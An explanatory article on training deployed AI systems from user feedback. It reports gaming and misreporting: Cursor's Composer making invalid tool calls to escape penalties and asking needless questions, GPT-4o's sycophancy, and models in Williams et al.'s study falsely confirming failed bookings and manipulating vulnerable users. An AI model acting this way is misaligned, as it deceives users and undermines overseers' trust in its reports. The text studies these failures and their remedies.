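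Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They deliberately hid which question each label answered, and used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data so that the prompt wouldn't reveal it. For prompts designed to get around safety rules, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. A model that estimated a range of scores did so in 13.4% of cases when they used the 1st percentile, but its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. Developers who know what each annotator was judging can instead train separate models, as Dai and colleagues did. The test covered only reward models, not a chatbot trained with one.

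A range of scores shows that customers disagree, but not what each one wants. A *personalised* reward, $r(x,y,u)$, also depends on the user, $u$. If the shop knew each customer's ranking, it could offer every customer their first choice, while any single offer would be the first choice of at most 60%. These rankings are hard to learn from hearts, because at one heart per thousand messages, a customer who sends 20 messages a year would leave one about every 50 years. The shop would have to rely on past conversations or on similar customers. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, basing rewards on users' histories added only 3.4 points to the win rate.

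Personalised rewards also can't settle conflicts between a customer and everyone else. A customer who approves only of replies that break the refund rules would train the assistant to break them for that customer. The shop would still need a separate reward or limit to enforce the rules, set by someone other than that customer.

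## What goes wrong when a deployed system is trained on its users' approval?

A shop's AI assistant can earn a thumbs-up by sending a refund or by falsely saying that it has sent one. The customer can't tell the difference until the money fails to arrive. Companies that train on live feedback report improvements, but they also report that some systems learned to raise their reward without doing better work.

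### Accepted code suggestions

The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Their account is first-hand, but they are describing their own company's product.

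In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$
0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25
$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would raise this threshold to 40%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step, so the model learns almost entirely from its own recent suggestions.

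The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers used to accept 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. The main benefit was fewer interruptions, since the number of useful suggestions hardly changed.

Acceptance is a fairly good measure here because programmers see the suggestion at once and usually know what they were about to type. But it doesn't reflect mistakes they overlook.

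### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Cursor's Composer model carries out longer tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe its five-hour update cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company converts users' reactions to the current version into rewards, updates the model, and runs automatic tests before releasing the new version.

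In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error. Training probably rewarded something close to the first two measures, so they are weaker evidence of quality than an independent check of the code would be.

Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes. One involved tool calls, which are its requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a completed task gets a reward of 1 and a failed one gets −1. If Composer completes a certain kind of task 20% of the time, a proper attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while an attempt with an invalid call is discarded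 and receives no penalty. Training then makes proper attempts at such tasks less likely, which can make invalid calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The other loophole let Composer avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to discourage asking too often. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

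Tab's example reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing. A Composer user has asked for a change and is still waiting for it. If each question had a reward of −0.3, Composer would still score higher by asking than by making an edit with an expected reward of −0.5, but not one with an expected reward of −0.2.

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that real users are also more likely to catch it. A model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object, and each hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

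### Flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Giving more weight to users' ratings can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, even if the main reward still favours honesty.

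The new version generally did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on harm caused by malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

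The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage, and the update had trained the model to get better thumbs ratings. If users approve of flattery, training increases it, and the added flattery then improves the test results.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

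OpenAI said in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second post, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned to take testers' impressions more seriously and to try some updates first on volunteer users.

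Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, was more sceptical. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI's two posts don't show how much the ratings contributed, since they don't compare versions trained with and without them.

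### Manipulation aimed at a few users

The GPT-4o update affected so many conversations that OpenAI noticed within days. Harm to a small group of users is harder to detect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on the approval of simulated users in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the simulated users approve of | What the model learned |
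| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Good news, because they can't see that the booking failed | To claim that it had succeeded |
| Advice about a risky choice | Replies that follow a good experience with the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To support even extreme views |

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. Each round of training had three steps:

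1. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.
2. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down.
3. They updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single good and bad replies and doesn't need pairs.

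Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one example from Williams and colleagues, a user asks for a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The reservation system returns an error, but the trained model tells the user it has booked a table for Friday at 7:30.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users *gameable*, meaning a harmful reply could win their approval. The others preferred sound advice. Notes about each user, presented as the chatbot's memory, described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

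Average ratings would barely reveal that a system encourages only gameable users. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 4 points but lowers everyone else's by 6. Encouraging everyone would lower the average by 5.8 points. Encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.08, which an operator would see as a slight improvement.

In a follow-up test, the notes distinguished the groups only by favourite colour, and the model still learned to target users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because its safety training had made it more careful with people described as gullible. In another test, the opening messages contained no clue about who was gameable, so the model had to work it out from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others.

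### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This didn't reduce the harm much, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

GPT-4o mini filtered out harmful conversations before each update. The filter had four versions, including one with a list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed.

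In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to discourage users from booking. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), a talk about the study, gives the example of a user who wants tickets to an international film festival. The model replies that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggests starting with a shorter film. The filter had trouble detecting such replies, even though its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because removing one kind of manipulation leaves the incentive for others.

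Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not solve the problem in therapy conversations, so a developer could mistake a better score for a solution.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such explanations may reveal manipulation, but they don't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer.

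### What simulated users can and cannot show

These experiments show that training can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it and the model can recognise them, but they can't show how many real users would reward it. The researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of, made every booking fail, and let harmful choices lead to good experiences. The researchers acknowledge that parts of this setup are unrealistic, but argue that even a small minority of gameable users could be enough to produce manipulation. Testing the same situations on real people would have been costly and could have raised ethical problems.

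Real feedback is also much scarcer. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and users rate one conversation in a thousand. A million conversations would then produce about 20 ratings from gameable users, which may be too few for the model to learn whom to target. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had one conversation per week, the same rates would produce about 10,000 such ratings weekly.

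The failures that companies have described in deployed systems are less extreme. GPT-4o's flattery and the farewells that Meta's chatbot learned from users' heart reactions were general changes in behaviour. Neither OpenAI nor Meta reported that its model had singled out vulnerable users, but the usual tests would probably miss such targeting.

Paid annotators can also reward bad replies, but the model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will judge its reply. It may have a record of a user's earlier conversations, which makes a personalised reward possible but also makes it easier to identify people who can be manipulated.

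### Changing what users want

A user who is falsely told that a restaurant table is booked still wants the table and would object on learning the truth. A system can also gain approval by changing what users want, and then they may never object. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one has a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one has a reward of +100. If leaving him alone counts as 0, showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps has a total reward of

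$$
-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)
$$

The total is −100 for one step, 0 for two, and 800 for ten. A system that maximises the total over three or more steps will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Collecting more ratings or removing noise from them wouldn't help, because Bob's ratings accurately reflect what he wants at the time.

A system that considered only the next rating would not try to influence Bob, but it also would not learn to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks now and loses users' trust later. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore reduce flattery that users come to regret, but it could also increase the reward for influence that makes users easier to satisfy.

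Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him too, provided he wasn't already a conspiracy theorist. If he was, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would try to revive his interest if he lost it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count. All of them either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. One allows only behaviour that every possible version of Bob would consider at least as good as doing nothing, which in his case means the system has to leave him alone.

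Preventing all influence isn't a good solution, because people sometimes want to be changed. A pupil might hate the first maths lesson and enjoy all the later ones. The rewards could be the same as Bob's, but most people would approve of the lessons. Someone has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, because the rewards alone can't determine this.

This analysis shows which behaviour would maximise the reward, but not whether training would produce it. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective.

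### When users are polite about failure

A system can also get worse without manipulating anyone if it trains on failed attempts that users were polite about. *Learning through Discernment* tested this with language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. It ran 127 of these simulations, each covering up to a year.

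Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop in which users know whether a purchase is right. The smaller model initially scored about 13 out of 100 on test tasks. The table gives average scores from several experiments with somewhat different simulated users.

| Who chose what the model learned from | Day 14 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A check of the true outcome | 63.2 | 61 after a year (one life) |
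| The model itself | 27.0 | Not tested |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23.1 | 5 after a year |
| A separate reader of users' reactions | 22.5 | Not tested |
| A stricter reader that requires a clear verdict | 45.1 | 14.7 after 60 days |

The models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then declined. In five other runs, the judge was another small language model, which saw the user's request and reaction but not the result. Two of these runs reached scores of 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to 3 or below after the first night, because users who were giving up had thanked the model politely and the judge mistook their thanks for praise.

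The stricter reader first decided whether the user had given a clear verdict. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier reader. Four of its five runs reached 53 to 60 by day 14, but one collapsed after learning from a single give-up. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although nearly all their lessons were correct. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for models that learned from true outcomes, but nobody has tested whether this caused the decline.

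The models mostly learned to complete a purchase, and those that collapsed had largely stopped buying anything. The models didn't get better at choosing products, so these results may not apply to more complex skills.

Learning from a single failed attempt could do lasting damage. Of the 20 lives with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that one never learned from any attempt.

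The experiments also used τ²-bench, an extension of the τ-bench customer-service test. Customers in τ²-bench can't see the database that determines success, and they often thanked the assistant for tasks it had failed. The stricter reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

Feedback may not explain all of this decline, because learning from true outcomes also lowered the success rate, to 13%. About three-quarters of those correct lessons came from airline tasks, which may have weakened other skills. With only three lives for each method, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant. On airline tasks, however, the models that learned from true outcomes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for those that learned from customers' reactions.

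### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward captures what users want. Reward hacking occurs when it doesn't. Users can correct reward hacking only if they notice the harm and their reaction lowers the reward.

| Problem | Do users notice? | Does the reward fall? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composer's broken tool calls | Probably, if the task remains undone | No, because Cursor discarded the examples |
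| Composer's needless questions | Probably, because they are waiting for an edit | Not enough to discourage asking |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Some do, but others like it | Apparently not, since the A/B test looked good |
| A false booking confirmation | Not until later | No, it rises |
| Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist | He no longer considers it harmful | Only at first |

Cursor's examples give its argument limited support. Composer's users probably disliked its needless questions, but the reward didn't discourage those questions enough. Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor discovered the broken tool calls.

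The GPT-4o episode supports the argument better. Within days of the public release, users exposed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. But the reward didn't correct itself, and OpenAI's staff had to decide that the favourable ratings were misleading. Users can reveal a reward hack that the reward doesn't register, if the operator looks at other evidence.

The argument is strongest for mistakes that users discover quickly. If Composer writes code that doesn't run, the programmer will probably complain or delete it, and a later update can penalise that behaviour. If the code contains a security flaw that nobody notices, the edit stays and counts as a success. Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work longer between messages and receive rarer but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result.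 However, programmers may check 2,000 changed lines less carefully than 20.

Operators can check some outcomes that users can't see. A week after the system promises a refund, the shop could check its payment records and lower the reward if the refund hadn't been paid. This would catch invented refunds but not flattery, because payment records don't show whether a compliment was sincere. To detect flattery, OpenAI decided to rely more on expert testers, whose judgement is also a form of the human supervision that Kreutzer and colleagues wrote about in 2020.
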